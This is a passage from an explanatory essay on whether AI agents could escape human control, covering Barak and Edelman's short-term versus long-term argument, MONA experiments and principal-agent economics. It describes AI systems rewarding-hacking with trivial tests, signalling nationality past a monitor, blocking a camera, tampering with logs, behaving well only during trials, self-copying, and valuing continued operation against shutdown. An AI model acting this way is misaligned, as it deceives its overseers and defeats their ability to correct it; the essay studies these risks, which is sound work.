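He acknowledges that an agent that learned about its flaw, perhaps by reading his paper, might correct it or build a successor without it. The flaw might also spread and cause failures in ordinary use. Traps based on bad bets also work only if the agent follows the rules. An agent powerful enough to worry about could take the money from both boxes. If the overseers can make it follow the rules, they could often get the same behaviour by offering it a real reward.

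## A company run by AI against a company run by people with AI tools

Pelrine beat KataGo with a plan that another AI system had found. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that people would have this kind of help in any contest with an AI agent. They expect AI systems to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but they doubt that this would let an AI agent take control from people who are using AI too.

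Barak and Edelman compare two hypothetical firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one where AI systems do everything, including choosing the strategy. They think the AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with good tools, although most people would expect the AI firm to win if the human firm had no AI.

### Short-term and long-term goals

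Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits once the work is done. Designing a bridge is short-term, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing stocks to earn the highest return by next week is also short-term. Making a company as valuable as possible over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

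An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. It can explain the idea in a sentence, and people can check whether market share rises. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because the player has a good answer to every possible reply. The board would have to follow the strategy on trust for years. Barak and Edelman think sensible boards would refuse, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

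One reader found the examples of long-term and short-term jobs too neat. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies plan only for the next quarter. The criticism is fair, but the definition still holds because it depends on when people can judge a piece of work, not on who does it.

### Two hypotheses and six claims

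Barak and Edelman argue that loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second is that in several key domains, *only* AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful. They consider the second hypothesis necessary because a hostile AI with long-term goals would face people using AI systems with short-term goals. If those systems are nearly as useful as ones with long-term goals, people should be able to compete with the hostile AI.

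They make six claims that cast doubt on the second hypothesis:

| Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Skill at processing information brings smaller returns as the horizon grows | Complex systems become unpredictable, so sophisticated forecasts end up no better than simple rules |
| 2. People may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a long-term system | Researchers already find useful components inside neural networks, and checking an answer is easier than finding it |
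| 3. Computing power and data may limit what an AI system can achieve | A system that rewrites its own code still has the same hardware |
| 4. In reinforcement learning, the training signal may shrink exponentially with the horizon | A long series of actions offers many chances to reach a dead end |
| 5. Some powerful systems will come from short-term training objectives | Language models learn by predicting the next word |
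| 6. Short-term training will not reliably produce a long-term goal unless the goal is linked to the training objective | Training favours whatever improves the score on that objective |

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people want, wrote in a long commentary on the essay that he was unconvinced by its second claim, because he knew of no good example of anyone extracting a short-term module from a long-term planner. He responded to the third claim by pointing out that research keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance.

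The fourth claim was reasonable in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰) survive 100 steps, and the rest teach the system almost nothing. But developers increasingly use multi-step reinforcement learning to train language models, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) noted in *MONA*. These models have already learned a great deal from text, so they probably make far fewer fatal mistakes. With a 0.1% chance of a dead end at each step, 90% of attempts survive 100 steps and 37% survive 1,000. The survival rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but this is much less of an obstacle for a system that starts out competent.

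Barak and Edelman support the fifth claim by comparing training with learning on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. A model trained on a trillion tokens has read as much as that worker would in 500,000 years. (The essay gives five million years, apparently by mistake.) They infer that a system's basic abilities will come mostly from training, whatever it learns afterwards.

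### How far ahead a better forecaster can see

The first claim matters most for planning, because a planner has to predict the results of its actions. Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather, where small errors in measuring today's conditions grow into large errors later.

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some fixed size. Making the initial measurements k times as accurate then extends the forecast by

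2 × log₂(k) days

| Improvement in the initial measurements | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 |

Making the measurements a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by about twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only twenty more. Extending a ten-day forecast to a hundred days would require measurements about 35 trillion times as accurate. Better reasoning can make better use of existing measurements, but it cannot substitute for more accurate ones.

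The error of even the best weather forecast grows with time until a simple rule, such as predicting the average temperature for the time of year, does just as well. Beyond that point, a brilliant forecaster has no advantage over a mediocre one. Barak and Edelman expect the same in politics and business. One commenter added that extra skill should matter most at intermediate time ranges, because both forecasters do well on tomorrow and fail on the next decade.

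Another commenter objected that the weather stays within a familiar range, while money and technology can accumulate for decades. Barak replied that a simple rule can predict such trends about as well as a complex one. Even if so, a planner can benefit from a trend without predicting it better than anyone else. Suppose two firms start at the same size and are equally bad at predicting the next decade, but one makes slightly better decisions and grows 1% faster each month. After ten years it will be 1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3 times as large as its rival, without a ten-year plan. A human-led firm can keep up with an AI-run one if its AI advisers are just as good at monthly decisions, but it will fall behind if the chief executive often overrules good advice or takes too long to approve it.

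A planner can also correct its course along the way. An error that doubles every two days grows by 41% in one day. If the planner can halve the error every evening, the error shrinks by about 29% each day (1.41 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71), so the planner never needs to predict more than a day ahead. Similarly, people who oversee an AI agent don't have to foresee what it will do next year if they can check its work every day and undo the damage.

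### The test scores of Swedish chief executives

Barak and Edelman also argue that people in long-term jobs don't need exceptional cognitive ability. They cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues that compared Swedish men's occupations with their scores on army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
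| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The average chief executive of a large firm scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor scored higher than about 88%, yet the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, roughly three standard deviations above the mean.

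Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay, and a calculation supports him. Suppose running a large firm requires sixteen unrelated abilities that matter equally, and boards choose people in the top 0.1% for the total. Those people will average about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the total, but only 3.37/√16 = 0.84 above it on each ability. That is almost exactly the figure for large firms. Test scores can therefore look unimpressive even when boards select strictly and a higher score would make every candidate better. An AI system might also surpass people in several of the other fifteen abilities, such as judging character or negotiating.

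A commenter in the discussion mentioned another study of Swedish data, which found that chief executives with larger firms and higher pay had higher scores, although the effect was modest. All of these data are about people, so they can't show how useful it would be to be far more capable than the ablest person.

### Forecasting contests since 2022

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides more direct evidence on the first claim through tournaments that compare professional forecasters with AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 in the summer, which is a statistical tie. Four of the professionals still ranked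 above every individual bot.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Its results also suggest a tie more than an AI lead, but they are less certain because ForecastBench's organisers last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate.

The tie could mean that both sides have come close to the limit of what anyone can predict, which would support the first claim, or that the bots are about to overtake the professionals. The change from spring to summer was too small for us to tell which. If much better bots still tie with the same professionals in a few years, a limit will be the more likely explanation.

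These contests also have short horizons. Metaculus based its spring results on 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, whereas a corporate strategy can take years to succeed or fail. Planners also need a different kind of forecast, one that compares what would happen *if* they took one action or another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the open challenges. An AI system that can accurately predict an election may be much worse at predicting how the result would affect the stock market.

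### Hurricane forecasters with and without AI

Weather forecasting has improved since Barak and Edelman used it as their example. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head for Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

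By early September 2026, the model had also predicted that year's storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts or any other public model, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, as Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*.

These gains fit the arithmetic of the first claim. If errors double every two days, gaining one day is equivalent to cutting the error by 29%. An extra day is extremely valuable to people evacuating a coast, but it would hardly help anyone plan for the next decade. But the gains also show that earlier hurricane forecasts had not reached the limit of what anyone can predict. The claim implies that the returns to skill eventually shrink, but it doesn't establish how far ahead this happens in business or politics.

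The results are also relevant to the contest between the two firms, because the Center's specialists have used AI models since June 2025, which makes the official forecast the work of people with AI tools. The AI model alone predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast did, and the specialists could probably have improved their average accuracy by copying it. Similarly, Barak and Edelman mention that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines in "advanced chess" tournaments, but they know of no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Having the same tools as an AI opponent is therefore not enough to match it, because people also have to know when to accept the tools' output unchanged.

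The hurricane forecasters have nevertheless kept control. Dan Brown, who leads the Center's operations, told AFP that individual models' predictions can change wildly from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models to trust and how to combine them, and use live data from aircraft and satellites to judge a storm's structure. The model lacks two conditions for active loss of control, conflict and reach, because it has no aim that the forecasters might frustrate and it does not issue the official warnings.

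### Long-term aims that nobody intended

Christiano, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10–20%, agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined work. But he thought they had considered only one route to the second hypothesis, in which developers deliberately train AI systems to plan far ahead. He described two ways long-term aims could arise by accident.

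In one example, a company wants an AI system to write good code. The company could judge the code by reading it along with the system's explanation, but it would learn more by running the code and seeing how users respond in the first hour. However, rewarding good results in the first hour also rewards hiding bad ones, for instance by altering logs or faking user reports. Suppose the company discovers this weeks later and trains the system to stop. The system might learn to leave the records alone, or it might learn to tamper only in ways the company won't discover later. In the second case, the training has given the system a goal that extends weeks into the future.

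Christiano gives an example in which 5% of AI systems have long-term aims and behave well for now, while the other 95% tamper whenever doing so benefits them in the short term. If each round of corrections eliminated half of the remaining systems that tamper, those with long-term aims would make up 63% of those left after five rounds. He guessed a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

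Edelman replied that companies would have good reason to prevent this, since a dishonest AI system would harm them much as a dishonest employee does. He added that people would discover some of the tampering despite the cover-up and be alarmed. Christiano also expected companies to notice, but he thought they would often choose the quickest remedy, training the system against whatever they had caught.

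The other route is for a system to acquire a long-term aim by chance during training. It then has a reason to perform well, because good performance keeps training from changing that aim. Christiano thought there was about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem that simple measures could not fix. Edelman answered that it would have to happen almost every time to make the second hypothesis true, since otherwise people could still use the systems with short-term aims. Christiano agreed that things would be much better if it happened only sometimes, but people might not be able to tell which systems had long-term aims.

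This is a serious problem for the human-led firm because its strength comes from its AI engineers and advisers. If some of them have long-term aims of their own, the firm may be relying on systems that would rather help its rival. Cohen's argument about bribing AI guards raises the same problem.

### Whether one advantage would be enough

A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog objected that an AI agent needs only one domain in which elaborate plans give it a big advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such domain. For example, if there are twenty separate domains and each has a 5% chance of offering a decisive advantage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

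Another commenter thought the agent might not need a long plan. If it was bad at long-term strategy, it would choose a short plan that used its strengths, such as breaking into computers and copying itself onto as many as possible. People might be unable to reverse that, even if the agent could not predict what would happen next year.

Barak answered that defenders would also have AI tools for hacking. Both sides would search software for weaknesses, one to exploit them and the other to fix them, much as they do today. The essay also recommends using AI to write software that people can mathematically prove to be secure. A commenter warned that such a proof depends on its assumptions, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the hardware can get around it. Still, Barak's answer weakens the reader's objection, because an advantage would have to be decisive against people with short-term AI, and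 surely fewer domains allow that.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that an AI agent could manipulate people. They argue that a person's greater intelligence is little help in taking a bone from a dog. But a person can offer the dog something tastier in exchange, which another dog would never think of doing.

The essay mainly challenges two of the six conditions. It suggests that AI has little room to outdo people at long-term strategy, and that people can use short-term AI tools to close the gap. The evidence for the first claim is good for events that nobody can influence, such as the weather years from now, but weaker for plans that involve accumulating resources and correcting mistakes along the way. The second claim depends on whether people can trust their AI tools and use them without making the results worse.

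A contest between firms is also more constrained than a struggle for control, because both firms have to obey the law and the winner gains customers but is still subject to the courts. A hostile AI agent might break the law whenever it expected to get away with it. The thought experiment leaves out the owners of the AI firm, who might be unable to judge whether its AI chief executive was serving them.

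### Rewarding only what an overseer can understand

The second hypothesis would be false if developers could make AI systems just as useful without letting them learn long-term plans that people don't understand. Farquhar, Varma and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method meant to do this, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

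reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second part:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The system can still take steps towards a distant goal, but only if the overseer can see why they would help. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that takes effect several steps later.

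One experiment closely resembles an example from Barak and Edelman's essay, in which an AI programmer writes the tests for its own future work. They argued that the AI would not write a faulty test now to get easy rewards later, because its training rewards each task separately. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its rewards rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, which rewards each step separately, its rewards were lower but its programs were better. Barak and Edelman were therefore right about this kind of training, but ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards together.

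In another experiment, a model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model performed about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality.

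The last experiment used a small grid, where an agent received 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. By first blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and collect 2 points. The extra point outweighs the step penalty if this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but a suitable horizon could still keep it from blocking the camera.

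MONA works only if approval does not depend on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. MONA also cannot prevent single-step tricks, such as hard-coding the expected answers into a program.

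MONA's main drawback is that a system trained with it cannot learn good plans that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. A system trained with MONA could still surpass people, because it is easier to recognise a good plan than to invent one. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for systems like those of early 2025, whose mistakes they expected people to detect and correct.

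Whether companies would accept this drawback depends partly on what they measure. A software firm that tests its programs thoroughly would prefer the MONA model, but a bank that looked only at whether borrowers repaid would prefer the model that secretly used nationality, because its decisions were more accurate. In cases like the bank's, competition could favour the system with the longer horizon, as the second hypothesis predicts.

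How much a company would lose by using only plans that its managers can understand also depends on Barak and Edelman's first claim. It would lose little if elaborate long-term plans usually fail in an unpredictable world, but a lot if they often succeed. The MONA experiments are too simple to settle this, since two of them had only two steps and the third involved pushing boxes around a grid.

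## Owners who employ managers abler than themselves

MONA rules out any plan that the overseer cannot recognise as good. Most employers don't restrict their employees this way. Shareholders appoint chief executives who know the business better than they do, patients let surgeons operate on them, and ministers rely on officials who have worked on the same policy for twenty years. The less skilled side usually stays in charge because it can choose the goal and replace whoever pursues it. Economists have studied such relationships formally since the 1960s.

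### Hidden knowledge and hidden action

In economics, the agent who carries out a task can have two advantages over the principal who delegates it. The agent may know something the principal doesn't, such as whether a patient really needs the operation a surgeon recommends. This is called hidden knowledge. The other advantage is hidden action, which is what the agent does unobserved, such as how carefully the surgeon operates. A bad result does not prove carelessness, since some patients do badly even after careful surgery.

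Different goals alone do not create the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that a principal who knew everything the agent knew could in theory write a contract that made the agent act as the principal wished, even if their goals differed. An agent who shares the principal's goals may still do something unwanted if the two have different information.

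Principals' main tools are paying for good results, auditing the work, making agents compete for the job, and taking those who cheat to court. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies some of these to AI, comparing checks on a language model's output with a board's supervision of management. None of these tools is complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that contracts between people usually don't specify what the agent should do in every situation. A bonus also rewards whatever the contract measures, which, as with any proxy objective, may differ from what the principal wants.

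### How often an owner has to audit

Suppose a manager can divert some of a firm's money. She gains 1 if nobody notices and loses 9 if the owner catches her. If the chance of that is p, her expected gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

The manager's expected gain from diverting money is negative when p, her chance of being caught, is above 10%. If an audit finds half of all diversions, an owner who audits at random 20% of the time will catch a diverting manager 10% of the time, so auditing slightly more often is enough to deter her. The owner doesn't need to understand the accounts as long as the auditor does.

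A cleverer manager might hide diversions so well that an audit finds only one in twenty. Even under constant auditing, she would then expect to gain 0.5 from each diversion. The table gives the break-even points for other rates of discovery.

| Diversions that an audit finds | How often the owner must audit if she stands to lose 9 | What she must stand to lose if the owner always audits |
|---|---|---|
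| 50% | 20% of the time | 1 |
| 20% | 50% of the time | 4 |
| 10% | Always | 9 |
| 5% | No amount is enough | 19 |
| 1% | No amount is enough | 99 |

The last column suggests a remedy. The owner could give the manager more to lose by paying her so well that dismissal would cost her 19. Economists call the extra pay an agency rent, and she earns it only because she could steal with little risk. This remedy is limited because a manager cannot lose more than she has.

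Audits can also expose a manager they fail to deter. With a 5% chance of discovery each time, she would get away with nineteen diversions on average before the owner caught and replaced her. A large firm can survive that if each diversion is small, but discovery comes too late if a single diversion lets her escape the owner's control.

Auditors need a reason to look, too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI "solver" that may give a persuasive wrong answer and an AI "auditor" that decides whether to check it. At the point where neither would gain by changing its behaviour, the solver behaves well with probability

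(auditor's reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (auditor's reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If these are worth 10, 1 and 2, the answer is 9/12, or 75%. The solver's punishment does not appear in the formula, so making it harsher lets the auditor check less often but does not change the rate of good behaviour. A principal who wants a higher rate has to change the auditor's rewards.

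Trained systems may not settle at this point, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards while both sides were learning. In an experiment with a small language model, one agent wrote programs and another checked them, and adjusting the rewards reduced hallucinated answers by up to 52%.

### Do abler agents cost their principals more?

In 2019 Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable proxies ever more effectively and some of them seek influence, until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this would be an agency failure far larger than any that economists had found. He expects agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose a firm produces 100 and loses 5 to its agents, so its owners keep 95. If abler agents raise output to 1,000 and losses grow in proportion, the owners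 lose 50 and keep 950. They would be worse off than before only if the agents took or wasted more than 905, over 90% of the total.

Hanson also notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the losses for the employer in these models are typically modest. Agency problems get worse when, among other things, actions are hidden, results are noisy, or agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. Economists have not found that intelligence makes these problems worse, all else equal. Hanson suspects that even a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better by choosing abler ministers. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

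Much depends on "all else equal". In the audit example, the manager's ability matters only because it changes how many diversions an audit finds. If that number stayed the same, an abler manager would probably be good for the owner. But Hanson's list includes hidden actions and easy coordination, and a far better planner could plausibly hide more of its actions and coordinate more easily.

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature, consulted several specialists in contract theory, and concluded that the literature offers little evidence either way about catastrophic AI risk. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas people who worry about AI accidents expect the agent to do something nobody thought of. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans less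 acidic, and it invents a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model in which the principal already knows about the catalyst rules out this kind of accident by assumption.

Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This weakens Hanson's point about infinitely smart agents, because the principals in standard models are usually as smart as the agents. The models' results are also sensitive to small changes in assumptions, and most models rely on courts to enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security may offer closer comparisons, since bodyguards have sometimes killed the leaders they protected.

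Hanson answered that real employers are often unaware of what their staff could do, so economists would have had good reason to model that unawareness if their existing theories explained real firms badly. He thought anyone who disagreed should build such a model. The economists who spoke with Carlier and Davidson expected to learn little from such a model, because its conclusions would follow almost directly from its assumptions about the unforeseen action.

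Christiano said that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Ordinary ones could add up. If AI agents acquired 1% of their owners' wealth every year, saved all of it and earned the same return as their owners, they would hold half after 69 years. Competition might keep the rents down, since copying an AI system is much cheaper than training another surgeon. But agency theory covers only what an agent takes from the principal. If a manager uses her rent to buy a gun and later shoots the owner, economists wouldn't count the shooting as an agency loss.

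### The eight-year-old heir and the slow chief executive

In a 2021 essay, Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run his trillion-dollar company. The heir is in a much worse position than Hanson's young monarch. Cotra divides the applicants into Saints, who want to help him; Sycophants, who do whatever pleases him in the short term; and Schemers, who want the company for themselves.

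The boy could ask the applicants to explain their strategies, but he can't tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. He could hire whoever makes the decisions he would make, but a company run on an eight-year-old's judgement would soon fail. He could also give each applicant a trial period and choose the one with the best results, but a Sycophant would arrange results that pleased him, and a Schemer would behave perfectly until the trial was over. In the same way, an AI financial adviser trained to make its clients money might put their money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays excellent returns until it collapses.

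The two children differ mainly in who else is around them. In Cotra's analogy, the heir has no trusted adult and can't check references. A real heir would have trustees, auditors and a court, all run by adults about as capable as the manager, and a monarch would have rival ministers. Comparing how often advisers have deposed child rulers and adult rulers might show how well such protection works. Developers, unlike the boy, can also copy an applicant, put the copies through thousands of different trials and delete the ones they dislike, but this helps only if some trial makes a Schemer behave differently from a Saint.

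The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Control Inversion* (2025), gives an analogy that holds even if every employee is honest. A human chief executive runs a rapidly growing company that operates at fifty times the executive's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass for the staff, and a one-hour meeting lasts two days for them. In Clark's retelling (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the employees mean well but develop ways to "route around" the executive because otherwise nothing would get done, which is a passive loss of control. Aguirre thinks meaningful control requires being able to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The executive might keep the formal power to do all of this and still not know when to use it.

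Slowness alone doesn't have this effect, though. An executive who checked on the company once a day by her own clock would do so every 50 company days, or about seven times a year. Many boards of directors meet about that often and can still dismiss a chief executive. They can do this because certain decisions have to wait for them and auditors who work at the company's speed prepare the information they need. If the executive ran at one five-thousandth of the company's speed, her daily check would come every fourteen years, and she would depend almost entirely on the auditors.

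Making a company wait also puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. Aguirre expects competition to push developers to delegate more and more. He allows that people might keep control of a superintelligent system by using formally verified designs and expanding its abilities gradually, but he thinks this would require developers to reverse nearly all their current priorities.

### Which checks on managers could people apply to AI?

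Owners give managers reach and resources, and they hire able ones because better planning improves the results. Economists also assume some conflict of interest. An ordinary firm therefore comes close to meeting four of the six conditions for active loss of control: conflict, reach, headroom and resources. Owners keep control largely because they have equalisers and usually discover serious trouble in time. Both depend on people of similar ability, rivals who report on one another, courts, and mortality, and these checks may be missing for AI agents.

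An owner who can't read the accounts can hire an accountant as able as the manager. For an AI agent, the obvious substitute is another AI system, but how well it can oversee the agent depends heavily on the gap in ability between them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses four games to estimate how often weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game but only 9% to 14% in the other three, which included finding hidden flaws in code. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

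Developers could close the gap in ability completely by having a copy of the agent audit its work, which no employer of people can do. But the copy would probably share the agent's aims and blind spots, so an auditor of similar ability is much easier to supply than an independent one. The same doubt applies to people who use AI tools to audit the agent, because they have to trust the tools.

Colleagues and outsiders also watch human managers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, found that employees exposed 17% of alleged frauds, while the media and regulators from outside finance each exposed 13%. But economists estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, based on the extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients after the auditing firm collapsed. Companies survive undetected fraud partly because it rarely puts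 a manager permanently beyond the law.

AI agents can also report on one another, but how often they do so varies widely between models. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) tested agents working alongside a cheating teammate. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87–97% of their final reports, compared with 0–20% for the other models. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference, with overall reporting rates of 31% and 29%.

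Training can also weaken agents' habit of reporting to people. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained groups of agents on collective rewards and tested them in simulated crises. No agent revoked the human committee's control in 300 runs, but reports to people fell sharply during training in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios and did not recover. The researchers suggest this happened because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they did not test that explanation.

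Developers could directly reward AI agents for detecting and reporting collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes dedicated whistleblower agents for this purpose. Even uncertain reports could trigger audits and make cheating riskier. Cotra describes optimists who would similarly reward Sycophants, which seek human approval, for exposing Schemers. Pessimists expect most advanced systems to be Schemers, which would not care about approval and would do better by cooperating with one another. The experiments so far can't settle this disagreement because they test agents that gain little by staying silent.

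Courts are harder to replace. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses AI agents using the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A court can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, which gives the company a reason to supervise the agent. But fines or prison can't deter the agent itself unless it has something it wants to keep. The researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a more basic objection to Hanson's argument, that institutions might not be able to enforce contracts against advanced AI at all. People would presumably stop employing agents they couldn't hold to a contract, if they found out in time.

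Giving an AI agent something to lose may deter it from misbehaving, but it could also create the conflict its owner fears. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes rewarding long-lived agents with computing power, authority and continued operation according to their verified record. In 240 trials with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but this made them more capable, not more loyal. An agent that valued its continued operation would have a reason to behave well while its owner was watching, but also a reason to resist being switched off.

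Human managers can gain only so much by patience, because they retire and die, and their heirs and rivals divide what they have accumulated. The 69-year calculation assumes that nothing similar happens to AI agents. Developers could impose a similar limit by giving agents fixed terms, erasing their memories and returning their assets to the owner. But the market for personal agents is moving in the other direction, since several products now keep an account, a mailbox and a long-term memory for each agent. A fixed term is also a weak limit on an agent that cares about what happens afterwards and can leave instructions for its successor.

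*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep operating after their owners die, when nobody is left to notice or correct a gradual change in their behaviour. It points out that the usual proposals for governing AI agents, such as oversight duties and liability, assume an owner who is still watching and whom others can find. Owners could reduce this risk by giving agents permissions that expire unless a living person renews them, as long as the agents can't renew the permissions themselves.

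## Financial markets and the limits of outplanning everyone else

An AI agent acting without its owner's permission would have to pay for computing power, equipment and human help. Financial markets seem an obvious source of the money, because they reward accurate predictions and a trader needs little more than an account and an internet connection. People who expect superior planners to escape control often argue that such an agent would get rich first and then buy whatever it lacked. Sceptics answer that competition, the limited size of markets and luck restrict what any trader can earn.

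### Prices that few people can outguess

According to the efficient market hypothesis, the price of a share already reflects the available information about it. Suppose a share costs $100 and everyone learns that it will be worth $110 tomorrow. Buyers will bid the price up to about $110 today, because anyone who pays less will make a profit. Tomorrow's price change then depends on news that nobody has yet. Versions of the hypothesis differ in whether the available information includes only past prices, all public information, or also what company insiders know. Prices can't be perfectly efficient, because then nobody would earn anything from the research that keeps them accurate.

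Competition among traders also destroys predictable price patterns. If shares reliably rose on Fridays, traders would buy on Thursdays and the rise would come a day earlier. *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (Yudkowsky, 2009) takes its title from this tendency.

He later extended the idea of efficiency to AI in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the reference website Arbital. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates are wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect to know that its estimate is too high. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as any strategy you can think of. Both definitions apply within a particular domain.

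*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the stock market as a real example of something smarter than any person, in a domain broader than chess. An uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes its games overlooks that the price already reflects those games. Similarly, someone who spots a flaw in a superintelligence's plan should assume that the superintelligence may have spotted it too.

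This is good advice about an efficient agent, but efficiency is a much stronger property than superiority. KataGo would beat Pelrine at ordinary Go, but when he was about to capture a ring, he knew that its estimate of a 99% chance of winning was far too high, so it was not epistemically efficient relative to him. Stockfish without its queen was not instrumentally efficient relative to players who could think of better traps. Markets come close to efficiency because anyone who finds an error can earn money by correcting it, but a single agent may have nothing similar to expose its errors.

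### How a trader's own orders reduce the profit

Someone who does find an error can make only a limited amount of money from it. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $10.01, and so on. A person who buys 10,000 at once pays $10.09 each for the last 1,000 and $10.045 on average. Other traders may also notice the buying and raise their prices.

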